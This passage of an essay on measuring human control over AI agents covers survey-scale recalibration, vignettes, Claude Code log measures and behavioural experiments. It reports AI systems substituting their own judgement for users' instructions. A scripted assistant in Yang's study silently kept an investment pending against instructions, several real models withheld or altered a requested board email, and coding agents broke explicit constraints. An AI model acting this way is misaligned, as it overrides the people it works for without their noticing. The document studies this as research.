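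People within a single country also use answer scales differently, even when the country is very uniform. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) reports three national surveys of Qatari citizens between 2013 and 2015. Use of the scale differed by age, sex, social class and education when people rated their economic situation and their political say. The differences were large enough that ignoring them produced misleading conclusions. In the United States, Grol-Prokopczyk found that racial and ethnic groups differed in how they rated political say.

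*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* found that differences in how people use scales had little to do with their social background. This is compatible with the differences that vignettes pick up, because the paper measured whether people space the steps of a scale evenly. A group can do that and still start from a lower threshold.

Besides convenience, other things can distort a comparison between people who use AI agents and people who don't. The groups may already differ in age and education, and using an agent may change people's standards.

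### Three ways an answer can change

If Zhou is right about growth, thresholds can also shift over time within one country. When they do, answers to the same survey question from different years are no longer on the same scale. Researchers studying attempts to improve organisations encountered this problem in the 1970s. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain three kinds of change that Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager had distinguished in 1976.

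Alpha change is a change in the thing being measured, while the person's use of the scale and understanding of that thing stay the same. Suppose Petra dreads official letters and starts using an assistant that writes them well. Her landlord finally repairs the heating, she feels more in control of her housing, and her answer rises from 4 to 7. Her felt control has really changed, but her influence may not have changed as much, as the steering assistant showed.

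Beta change is recalibration. Bedeian and colleagues give the example of someone who rates a behaviour 2 at first and later rates identical behaviour 3. Familiarity with AI could shift people's standards in either direction. Someone who has watched an agent rearrange a whole trip in a minute may come to expect that much before saying they have "a great deal" of control, and rate a week 6 that they would once have rated 8. Someone who has spent two years picking from an agent's three suggestions may come to regard that as plenty of control, and give an 8 where they would once have given a 5.

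Lower standards are the more worrying case, because they can hide a loss. Suppose felt control is normally distributed across a population, and people answer "a lot" if they are at least half a standard deviation above the average, as about 31% will be. If everyone's felt control then falls by half a standard deviation, the share answering "a lot" should drop to about 16%. But if the threshold falls by the same amount, the share stays at 31% and the survey shows no change. The gap between Chinese and Mexican respondents' lowest thresholds was about twice as large as this shift.

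Gamma change is a change in what people think the question is about. Omar used to think that he controlled his money if he knew where every payment went. Now that an AI agent pays his bills and moves his savings, he thinks of control as being able to stop the agent. He might answer 7 both times, but he would be rating his knowledge of his payments the first time and his ability to stop the agent the second. Bedeian and colleagues say that such a change makes comparing earlier and later answers "virtually meaningless". Gamma change may be the hardest kind to avoid when AI acts for people, because delegation gives them good reasons to rethink what control is.

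### Telling the three apart

Researchers can detect recalibration by asking people to rate the past again. Suppose Sam rates his control at 6 before he gets an agent and at 6 a year later. He then looks back and rates his control before the agent at 4. This lower rating of the same period suggests that his standards have risen by two points. By his new standards, his control has risen from 4 to 6, although his two original ratings were the same.

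This method relies on memory. Sam may say 4 because he likes his agent and now remembers the time before it as worse than it was. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, had 110 students rate a university course early in the term and again around the first exam. The second time, the students also rated how they had felt about the course in the first week. On most measures, these remembered ratings were more favorable than the ones they had given at the time. Either their standards or their memories may have changed, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

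Bedeian and colleagues use ideals as a fixed point. They ask people at both times how much of something they have and how much they would like. If someone's ideals all rise by one point, the method treats this as a sign that the person's whole scale has moved up by one. It then adds a point to the first rating of actual conditions, so a rise from 5 to 6 counts as no change. But ideals can change for other reasons. Paul wanted a say in fewer decisions after a year with the delivery app, and this method would count his lower ideal as a different way of using the scale.

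Gamma change can show up as a change in which answers correlate. If people's answers to the control question used to correlate with their answers to "I make my own decisions", and now correlate with their answers to "I can stop things I don't want", they have probably changed what they mean by control. Schmitt and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the same underlying factors explained the answers at both times. The test needs several questions about control, so it would not work for a survey with only one.

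Two of the three methods compared for separating the kinds of change led to fairly similar conclusions, but the one based on ideals led to rather different ones. The event studied was an exam in one psychology course, which is minor and may have caused little change to detect.

Vignettes offer another fixed point. If people rate the same vignette higher in 2030 than in 2026, their standards have probably fallen. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) asked 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate the quality of life of 16 invented patients. Three to six months later, 93 of the 100 rated them again. Agreement between a patient's two ratings of a vignette ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. The patients also thought aloud, but this did not show whether they had changed how they decided on a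 rating.

That is discouraging for tracking individuals. If a vignette's rating varies this much on its own, subtracting it from a person's answer may add more error than it removes. The result is less discouraging for tracking a population, because the ratings moved in no consistent direction and the average did not change significantly for 13 of the 16 vignettes. Researchers could therefore monitor a vignette's average rating for signs of recalibration, even if they can't correct each respondent's answer.

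### Vignettes about delegation

A vignette about delegation should keep the situation the same and vary only how far the result depends on what the person wants. These three, which I have made up as an illustration, are about electricity:

1. Lena has an AI agent that arranges her electricity contract. Every year it shows her several offers. She picks one or tells it to keep looking, and it always signs the one she picks.
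2. Tina has an AI agent that arranges her electricity contract. Every year she tells it whether she wants renewable power. Half the time it does what she asks, and half the time it signs the cheapest contract.
3. Nadia has an AI agent that arranges her electricity contract. Every year she tells it that she wants renewable power, and she gets it. The agent signs the same renewable contract for all its customers, whatever they ask for.

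After reading about each woman, respondents would answer "How much control does she have over whether her electricity is renewable?" from 1 to 10, having first answered the same question about themselves. Male respondents would read about men instead. By the influence formula, Lena has an influence of 1, Tina 0.5 and Nadia 0. If an offer of each kind is always available, Lena gets whichever kind she wants. Tina's request makes a difference only in the half of cases when the agent obeys her, because the cheapest contract is equally likely to be renewable whatever she asked for.

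Nadia always gets what she wants, and Tina sometimes doesn't. People who rate Nadia as having more control than Tina probably understand control as getting the right result. If many respondents do this, the vignettes do not form a single scale for them, and ranking their own answers against the three vignettes would make little sense. The share who do it would still be useful to know, and a rise over the years would be a sign of gamma change.

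The description of Nadia includes what her agent does for customers who want something else, which she may not know herself. A respondent whose own agent works the same way could rate Nadia 1 and herself 8 while using the scale consistently, because she has facts about Nadia's agent that she lacks about her own. Leaving out that detail would mean she lacked the same facts about both agents, but respondents would then have to guess what Nadia's agent does, and vignette equivalence would fail. I don't see a way to avoid both problems with vignettes alone.

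People who have never used an agent may also struggle to imagine Nadia's situation. In Topp and colleagues' interviews, patients who had never had an impairment were less likely to identify with someone who had it, and did not use the answers in the same way. Adding one or two vignettes about delegating to a person, such as an estate agent, might help.

Vignettes about technology will also become dated. An agent that signs contracts by itself may seem reckless to readers now and ordinary to readers in ten years, so the same vignette would no longer mean the same thing. King and colleagues suggest that in price indexes, where the goods people buy also change, each fixed point needs to last only a few years, as long as it overlaps with the next. A survey could replace one delegation vignette at a time, asking the old and new ones together for a few years before dropping the old one.

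## What logs and behavioural tests show about who decides

Someone who rates Nadia's control over her electricity contract at 1 and her own at 8 may not know what her own agent would have done if she had asked for something else. She can't learn this from a vignette. The company that runs the agent can at least look up what she asked for and what the agent then did. Researchers use such records to compute logged measures, which are indicators of control that don't depend on people's opinions of their own control.

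Most published measures based on logs come from programming, because coding agents keep a transcript of their work. In each turn of a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types a prompt, and the agent reads files, edits code or runs commands until it stops and waits for the next prompt. At the time of the main studies, it asked permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

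| Logged measure | How researchers compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision attribution | A model lists the decisions in a session and credits each to the person or the AI | Decisions nobody mentioned, and how much each one mattered |
| Actions per prompt | Agent actions divided by user prompts | How much of the work the prompt had already settled |
| Automatic approval rate | Share of sessions in which the agent never needs permission | Whether the person was watching |
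| Interruption rate | Share of turns that the person stops midway | Objections that come after the turn |
| Pushback rate | Share of prompts that correct or reject the agent's work | Objections the person never types |
| Share of code kept | Share of the agent's code that reaches the saved version | Whether the person read it |
| Automation share | Share of a person's AI sessions in which the system does the task with little input | Whether that little input settled the result |

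### Crediting decisions to the person or the AI

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyse about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and the standard for calling the work finished, while execution decisions settle details such as files, code and commands. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

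In a fairly typical session, a shop owner named Tarek might ask Claude for a program that emails customers who are late paying. He says who should get the email and when, and that he will be satisfied once a test message reaches his inbox. Claude chooses the programming language, the files and the commands.

A single figure combining planning and execution decisions would depend on how finely the model divides up the work. If it lists ten decisions of each kind, and Tarek made seven of the planning decisions and two of the execution decisions, he made 9 of 20, or 45%. If it splits the same execution work into 40 decisions and attributes eight to him, he made 15 of 50, or 30%, although he did nothing differently. Even separate figures for planning and execution count all decisions equally. Claude might have made only three of the ten planning decisions, but one of them could be whether the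 email threatens a late fee.

Making a decision also differs from influencing the result. If Tarek asks for Python and Claude would have used it anyway, he gets credit for a decision that changed nothing. If Claude chooses the wording of Tarek's email, Claude gets the credit, even though Tarek could have changed it by asking.

The model can also miss decisions that nobody discussed. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) points out that developers often leave important design decisions to agents without realising it. Aporia, the tool it describes, asks the programmer design questions, keeps the answers in a list the programmer can edit, and turns each answer into tests of the finished code. Only 14 programmers tried it, but a record like this would be a better basis for measuring influence than a transcript, because a researcher could change one answer and see whether the code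 changed.

Anthropic had no human labels for checking who was credited with each decision, since the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Indirect evidence is consistent with the credits, though. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

More actions per prompt do not necessarily mean less control. In sessions that the model rated as expert, each prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with five in novice sessions. An accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a program must enforce can get a long stretch of work from one instruction, and may have more say over the result than a novice who gives five vague ones. Most of the gap has other causes, however. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work,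 month, occupation and model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions. That is about 41% more from novice to expert (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), which covers research projects that people carried out with AI agents, also warns against reading a rising number of agent actions per human judgement as growing autonomy. Participants reported who had made each decision. In tasks they thought infeasible without AI, the final choice of goal counted as human even if the person had picked one of the AI's proposals. Agents generated most of the options, so a person could make every choice and still have little effect on which options were available.

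### One log, two readings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users skip manual approval more often than new users but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

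Once people are used to the agent, they give up the right to approve actions twice as often, and they still let 91 turns in 100 run without interrupting. This could be seen as a loss of human control. Anthropic interprets it as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners rarely need to stop Claude midway because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

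The interruption rate alone can't show whether people object more or less often than before, because someone who switches off approvals can no longer object by refusing permission. Suppose Hana, as a beginner, refuses permission in four turns out of 100 and interrupts in five. After she switches to automatic approval, she interrupts in nine. Jonas starts by refusing permission in 20 turns out of 100 and interrupting in five, and after the switch he also interrupts in nine. Both interruption rates rise from 5% to 9%, but Hana objects as often as before, while Jonas objects about a third as often.

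Even Jonas may not have lost control, since the agent may be making fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The reasons for interrupting also matter, because stopping a program that has frozen does little to steer it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, a model attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, hanging or excessive.

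Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the kind of person who uses the agent that heavily, rather than a change in users' habits.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about another 46% by typing a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten objections. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas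 Anthropic had found the opposite. The developers were early adopters who shared their work publicly, so these results may not hold for users in general.

### When an approval is not a decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. People evidently do refuse when they are deciding what Claude should do. Their near-constant approval of single actions is harder to interpret as evidence of control, even though each action goes ahead only if they say yes.

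Suppose two people each get 100 requests, three of them for actions they don't want. Greta reads every request and refuses those three. An action goes ahead with probability 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, so her influence, the difference between those probabilities, is 1. Viktor refuses three at random without reading any. Each action has a 0.97 probability of going ahead whether he wants it or not, so his influence is 0. Both approved 97% of requests, but a researcher could tell them apart by adding a few harmless fake requests that any attentive person would refuse.

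Many real users seem to fall somewhere between the two. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

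The survey found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom compensate with other safeguards. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in a given activity tended to approve more actions without close review, and none of the 110 associations between autonomy and safeguards was significant. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

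These are people's own accounts, from a sample that does not represent all developers, and some developers may not notice how little they read. Even so, the accounts supply information that the log lacks. The log of Viktor's session records when he clicked, but only he could report that he wasn't reading.

### Why counting human actions does not measure influence

Someone may also have a lot of influence without doing anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes a human "on the loop" as a person outside the main chain of events whose intervention could prevent, modify or override the system's decision. It then discusses a person who monitors the system and deliberately does not intervene. Suppose Ines watches an agent book her train tickets and would stop it if it chose the wrong train, but it never does. She gets the train she wants, and would have got a different one if she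 had wanted that, so her influence is 1. If she had fallen asleep, her influence might have been much lower, but the log would be the same.

Results that people accept are no easier to interpret. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote remained in the version developers saved. The share was 65.0% when agents wrote nearly all the saved code and 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. The agents may have followed the first group's wishes more closely, or those users may have checked the code less closely. A security scan gives the second explanation some support, since it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines when agents wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when the work was shared. But the projects may have differed in difficulty, and developers may have read the flawed code without noticing the flaws.

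Users' complaints are the best evidence in a log that they failed to influence the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data, for developers' objections to what an agent had done. In 38% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. For example, one agent took a request to split a list into pages as a request for endless scrolling.

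In these episodes the log records both what the developer wanted and how the AI departed from it, but only because the developer objected. Tang and colleagues left out developers who silently rejected the work or fixed the code themselves. Problems that developers never noticed would also be missing. The logs showed a resolution in only 9% of the episodes, so it is usually unclear what happened next.

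### What falls outside the record

Anthropic can't see what happens after a session ends. Tarek's program may send its emails every week for years or go unused, and either could follow a session that the model classified as successful. Anthropic's report on decisions also leaves out sessions in which nobody types prompts along the way. These sessions make up a substantial share of use and are likely to include those in which people delegate the most.

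A second problem is that AI models do most of the classifying, and they produce false positives. The model that Tang and colleagues used to find objections first flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. One common error was to report a failure because the agent had not behaved as the model judged it should, even though the developer was content. This kind of error makes a model a poor judge of whether people got what they wanted. Two people who checked 200 of the remaining records judged 93% to be genuine, but the model's ratings of how severe the damage was agreed with those of human experts only 64% of the time.

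Classification errors can also be mostly in one direction. Anthropic estimated that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. In manual checks, the model that classified the actions was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats these figures as upper bounds.

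All of Anthropic's figures come from its own products, and nearly half of the actions it recorded outside Claude Code were also in software engineering. Programmers can test a program by running it, so they may find it easier than people with legal or medical questions to let an agent act and step in later. Few users could compute such measures themselves, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

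### Changing the wish or the response

Logs rarely show what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. An experimenter can find out by changing the request, or by changing what the assistant does with the request and checking whether the result still matches it. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, took the second approach with 360 adults in the United States.

Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The fictional lead investor then withdrew $6,000. All participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant did so for 60 randomly chosen participants. For another 60, it wrote a letter that kept the investment pending, in line with their earlier enthusiasm, without pointing out the difference. Participants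 could read the whole letter before they sent it, asked for changes or held it back.

In the first group, 88.3% sent a letter, as did 86.7% of the second, so a count of completed tasks would show little difference. But the letter cancelled the investment for 88.3% of the first group and only 11.7% of the second. Because everyone had given the same instruction, the experiment provides only the first of the two probabilities in the influence formula. The other can't be below zero, so the second group's influence over whether a cancellation went out was at most 0.117.

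Participants whose letter was altered hardly noticed the interference. On seven-point scales, they rated how much the assistant questioned their decision at 2.57 and how much it tried to change their mind at 2.37, compared with 2.52 and 2.57 among people with the correct letter. In four other groups, the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked whether participants wanted its opinion. These participants rated the questioning much higher, between 4.02 and 5.00. Between 47% and 61% of them sent a letter, and every letter cancelled the investment. Participants did not rate their control, but they noticed the most effective interference least.

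It is less clear what they wanted by the end. Yang asked only after they had acted, and 34 of the 45 who sent the altered letter said they wanted the investment kept pending. The letter may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. But 26 of the 60 people with the correct letter also said they wanted to keep the investment pending. Only seven people in that group had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation and then said they wanted to keep the investment pending. Because people's wishes were this unstable, their earlier instruction is a better standard than their later answer, though an imperfect one.

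The assistant in this experiment followed a script, the money was imaginary and there was only one scenario, but real models make similar changes. In another of Yang's studies, six models each discussed a planned stock market listing with a simulated founder, who then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did what the founder asked. Another 36 wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay, and the other 45 withheld the email.

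Yang also varied the request. After a long conversation about a dismissed employee, a simulated executive asked for either a letter offering the job back or an announcement ruling that out. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, made unrequested changes, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases, to 28 of its 29 letters but only 1 of its 15 announcements. The earlier conversations also differed, so the request may not explain the whole gap. Five of the models also got such requests without any earlier conversation, and they delivered all 130 documents. Testing one instruction at a time would have missed the resistance that appeared after a conversation.

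Anthropic's employee market was close to a test of this kind, but each person's instructions were the same in every copy of the market. If Brian's agent had bargained hard in two copies and politely in the others, the difference in what he paid would have directly measured his influence over prices. The comparison would also have shown which instructions affect which outcomes. One participant asked his agent to bargain like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so throughout, so his wishes clearly affected how it talked. Requests for tough bargaining hardly changed prices, and Anthropic doubts that poor instruction-following is the reason.

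### Checking the result against the person

Researchers can also compare an agent's choices with those the person makes independently. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent. They later made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agent's. An agent given a person's written instructions matched 71% of that person's new choices, and an agent given the 13 earlier choices matched 74%. An agent given only two earlier choices did as well as one given the instructions.

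An agent can match a person's choices without being influenced by their instructions, because people often agree anyway. With two options, guessing matches 50% of the time, and in some pairs one lottery was plainly better, so an agent that ignored its instructions and picked the sensible option would have matched many people. One check is to run the agent again with a stranger's instructions. If it matched Ana's choices 71% of the time with her instructions and 68% with Ben's, hers would have added only three percentage points.

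Ellis and Huang also asked participants to choose one of the two agents to act for them. The share who picked the agent that represented them better was not significantly higher than chance.

People can defend a choice they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, by a different Wu (2026), 50 people read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one of each pair and explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

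The swap was easier to miss because the page showed only one answer and participants had little at stake. Wu cites earlier research in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the topic was their own moral views. Still, when people approve a finished result, even with a good reason, that is weak evidence that they chose it, because many would have explained an agent's result just as readily if it had ignored their choice.

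### Taking the person out

The most direct way to test whether a human step matters is to remove it. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (not the Vaccaro who tested feed settings) of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI made decisions together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. Where the AI was better than people, adding people lowered performance.

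When adding people makes decisions worse, that is a reason not to add them for better results, but it doesn't show that they lacked control. The human step still changed the results, whereas an approver who says yes to everything leaves them unchanged. Performance and influence can move in opposite directions, so researchers have to check whether particular decisions changed, as well as the average score.

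Researchers could also test whether a user's corrections change the result of a coding session. Suppose Tarek corrects Claude five times while it writes an email program for his shop. A researcher could give the agent his first prompt again, leave out the corrections and compare the two programs. If both send the same emails to the same customers, the log contains five human interventions that had no effect on which emails customers receive. Agents rarely write the same program twice, so the researcher would have to repeat the session several times with and without the corrections to tell their effect from chance.

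## Comparing people's answers with outside measures

A researcher can rerun Tarek's coding session without his corrections, but not a year of someone's working life. Researchers who study jobs have instead compared employees' ratings of their control with other people's ratings of the same jobs. The best-known comparison, which Bosma and colleagues published in 1997, comes from Whitehall II, a long-running study of the health of British civil servants. The civil servants rated their own control, and personnel managers rated the control each job allowed. Fujishiro and Koessler (2020), in *Comparing self-reported and O*NET-based assessments of job control*, report that the two ratings correlated moderately and predicted health about equally well.

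The match between employees' answers and managers' ratings suggests that the answers reflected more than mood. But everyone in the study worked in an office, and the correlation was only moderate, which leaves room for many disagreements. Managers and employees could disagree because managers know what a job allows on paper, while employees know whether their bosses let them use that freedom.

In studies of more varied jobs, workers and experts disagreed more in some groups than in others. Fujishiro and Koessler describe two Swedish studies. In one, by Hasselhorn and colleagues, blue-collar and skilled service workers in Stockholm rated their control higher than experts did, while white-collar workers and experts gave similar ratings. In the other, by Waldenström and Härenstam, experts agreed with men who reported a lot of control but not with women who did. The women may have overrated their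 control, or the experts may have overlooked the kinds of freedom that women's jobs involved. Debus, Koenig and colleagues point out that a supervisor's rating is also a perception and may have its own biases. When a worker and an outside judge disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Single answers and averages

Between 2002 and 2018, a national survey asked Americans about control at work. Fujishiro and Koessler compared the answers of 7,041 respondents in 437 occupations with a US Department of Labor database. For each occupation, the database gives the average answer of a sample of workers to questions such as how much freedom they have to make decisions without supervision. The correlation between respondents' own answers and the averages for their occupations was 0.35.

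The correlation of 0.35 could not have been much higher, because only 18% of the variation in the survey answers lay between occupations. The rest lay between people in the same occupation, and a database that gives every electrician the same figure can't reflect differences between electricians. Even a perfect database of this kind would correlate with individual answers at no more than √0.18, or about 0.42. Dividing 0.35 by 0.42 gives about 0.8, which is roughly how well the average answers for whole occupations match the database. The database also consists largely of workers' answers, so this match shows that workers agree with each other, and any error shared by a whole occupation would appear in both sources.

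When two electricians report different amounts of control, the difference may be real. Fujishiro and Koessler found that, among white men, each standard deviation of additional control in the database's ratings went with 36% lower odds of reporting fair or poor health. Among men from racial and ethnic minorities, the odds were only about 16% lower. When the researchers used the men's own ratings of control instead, the odds were about 31% lower in both groups. They suggest that supervisors may watch a Black worker more closely than a white colleague with the same job title, in which case the database's rating is the misleading one. However, the men also rated their own health, so a gloomy outlook could have lowered both ratings.

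Schneider, Mädler and Lang (2019), in *Comparability of Self-Ratings and Observer Ratings in Occupational Psychosocial Risk Assessments*, had 598 workers in Germany and 71 members of their companies' safety committees answer the same 48 questions about 22 kinds of work. The questions covered working conditions in general. On average, agreement between the workers' average and the committee's was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and for individual kinds of work it ranged from 0.39 to 0.86. Individual workers' answers were much less dependable, because the kind of work accounted for only about 15% of the variation in them. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k such answers:

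reliability = 0.15k ÷ (1 + 0.15(k − 1))

This is 0.15 for one worker, 0.64 for ten and 0.83 for 27. Schneider and colleagues found 0.77 for groups that averaged 27 workers.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a helpful assistant leads all its users to overrate their control by a point, the average of 27,000 answers will reliably be a point too high.

### Asking for facts

The wording of questions can bring people's answers closer to outside ratings. Spector and Fox (2003), in *Reducing Subjectivity in the Assessment of the Job Environment*, replaced general judgements of autonomy with questions about specific events. Seven of the ten items in their *Factual Autonomy Scale* begin with "how often do you have to ask permission", and the answers range from never to extremely often or always. Supervisors and coworkers agreed with employees more closely on this scale than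 on an older, more general one. Schneider and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between workers' and supervisors' ratings. Answers on the new scale also depended less on whether employees liked their jobs.

A similar question for someone who uses an AI agent might be "In the past week, how often did your agent send a message that you had not read?" The agent's log could confirm the answer, though factual questions like this are easier to check partly because they cover less. Having to ask a boss for permission reduces an employee's control, but an agent that must ask for permission gives its user more control, provided the user reads the requests. Users who approve nearly everything, as many coding agent users do, could truthfully report that their agent always asks and still have little influence over what it does.

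### What the answers predict

Researchers often defend a survey question by showing that it predicts something important. *Relations of Job Characteristics from Multiple Data Sources* (Spector and Jex, 1991) compared three measures of the jobs of state civil service employees in the United States: the employees' own reports, other people's ratings of the written job descriptions, and ratings from an official dictionary of occupations. The employees' reports agreed only modestly with the other two. They also correlated with job satisfaction, frustration, anxiety, plans to quit and visits to the doctor, whereas the outside ratings correlated reliably with little except visits to the doctor. This may be because job descriptions leave out what makes work frustrating, or because frustrated people describe the same job as worse.

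The same uncertainty affects research on job control and heart disease, which has made job control well known outside psychology. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*. In the 13 studies that measured job strain (high demands combined with low control) by asking people about their own jobs, strain was associated with an 18% higher risk. In seven that instead used typical ratings for each person's occupation, the increase was 6% and not clearly different from zero. Low control by itself was associated with a 10% higher risk across 20 studies.

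Ill or anxious people may describe their work more negatively, which would inflate the 18%. Using typical ratings for an occupation ignores differences between colleagues, which would make the 6% too low. Education may also explain part of the link. Job strain at the start of a large Danish study no longer predicted heart attacks once the researchers adjusted for education as well as income. Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish a causal effect, and that any effect is probably small.

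Even a strong and certain link between people's answers and their health would not show that the answers measure influence. Feeling powerless may be stressful whether or not the feeling is correct, so answers that measure only felt control could still predict heart attacks well.

### Remembered and recorded screen time

Outside ratings of a job are still opinions, but for time spent on phones and social media, researchers have been able to compare people's answers with records for more than a decade. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and recorded use. If both followed a bell curve, the person who reported more use in a pair would actually have used more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

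Across 49 comparisons of average use, people's average estimate came within 5% of the recorded average in only three, was too high in 23 and was too low in 23. No fixed correction would help, because lowering every answer by the same proportion would make the estimates better in some studies and worse in others. Questionnaires about problematic use, which ask people to judge their own habits, correlated with recorded use at only 0.25. Questions about control ask for a harder judgement, because influence depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something else.

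Some of the mismatch comes from the logs. Parry and colleagues note that tracking software may count an app running in the background as active use, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Logs and answers may also cover different activity. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study by Junco in which students reported an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software did not track their phones, so some of the 119-minute difference may have been time they spent using Facebook on those phones.

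The period a question covers also affects how closely answers match outside measures. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, phones recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use among 495 adolescents. The adolescents reported an average of 1.63 hours when asked straight after the tracking, and 1.44 hours when asked about the past year. The group was accurate on average straight after the tracking, but individual adolescents may have been far off in both directions.

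A survey can rank people correctly even when their answers are too high or too low. Johns and Miraglia (2015) found that people's own reports of absence from work ranked them reasonably well compared with employers' records, but understated how much work they had missed. The understatement has shrunk over the years, which distorts trends. If people once reported half their absences and now report three quarters, reported absence will rise by 50% with no change in actual absence. Reports of control could likewise change as people get used to delegating, even if their actual influence stays the same.

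A log can show that an answer is wrong only if both measure the same thing. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), 20 people used four versions of TikTok for 4 to 12 minutes each. In the standard version, videos played automatically in an endless feed. In another, users had to tap to start each video, which raised their average score on a sense-of-agency questionnaire from 4.56 to 5.25. However, the logs showed no statistically significant change in how often people scrolled. The average time between scrolls was 15.4 seconds in the standard version and 17.2 seconds with tapping.

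Each tap decided whether a particular video played, and the time between scrolls does not reflect that decision. The scrolling results are therefore not enough to conclude that tapping only made people feel more in charge. With only 20 participants, the study could also easily have missed a real change in scrolling.

### Collaboration in interviews and automation in logs

Similar mismatches appear in the first large comparison of what people say about their AI use with what logs show. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentative, meaning that it worked on tasks with them, and 35% as automative, meaning that it did the tasks for them. In the company's latest analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% involved automation, with the rest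 unclassified.

The 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks, so the two figures can differ this much even if nobody exaggerates their part in the work. Suppose each of 100 people brings ten tasks to an AI system. Sixty-five of them collaborate on six tasks and hand over four, and the other 35 collaborate on two and hand over eight. If everyone describes their main way of working truthfully, 65% will call it augmentative, but the whole group will have collaborated on only 65 × 6 + 35 × 2 = 460 of the 1,000 tasks, or 46%.

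Anthropic offers five possible explanations. One is that the interviewees may differ from the people whose conversations it had analysed. It recruited them through online platforms for paid tasks, though all had another main occupation. In the general sample, 17% worked in education. Another is that people may use different AI products for different jobs. A teacher who plans lessons with one chatbot and has Claude translate letters to parents could correctly call her use of AI collaborative, while Claude's logs would contain only the translations.

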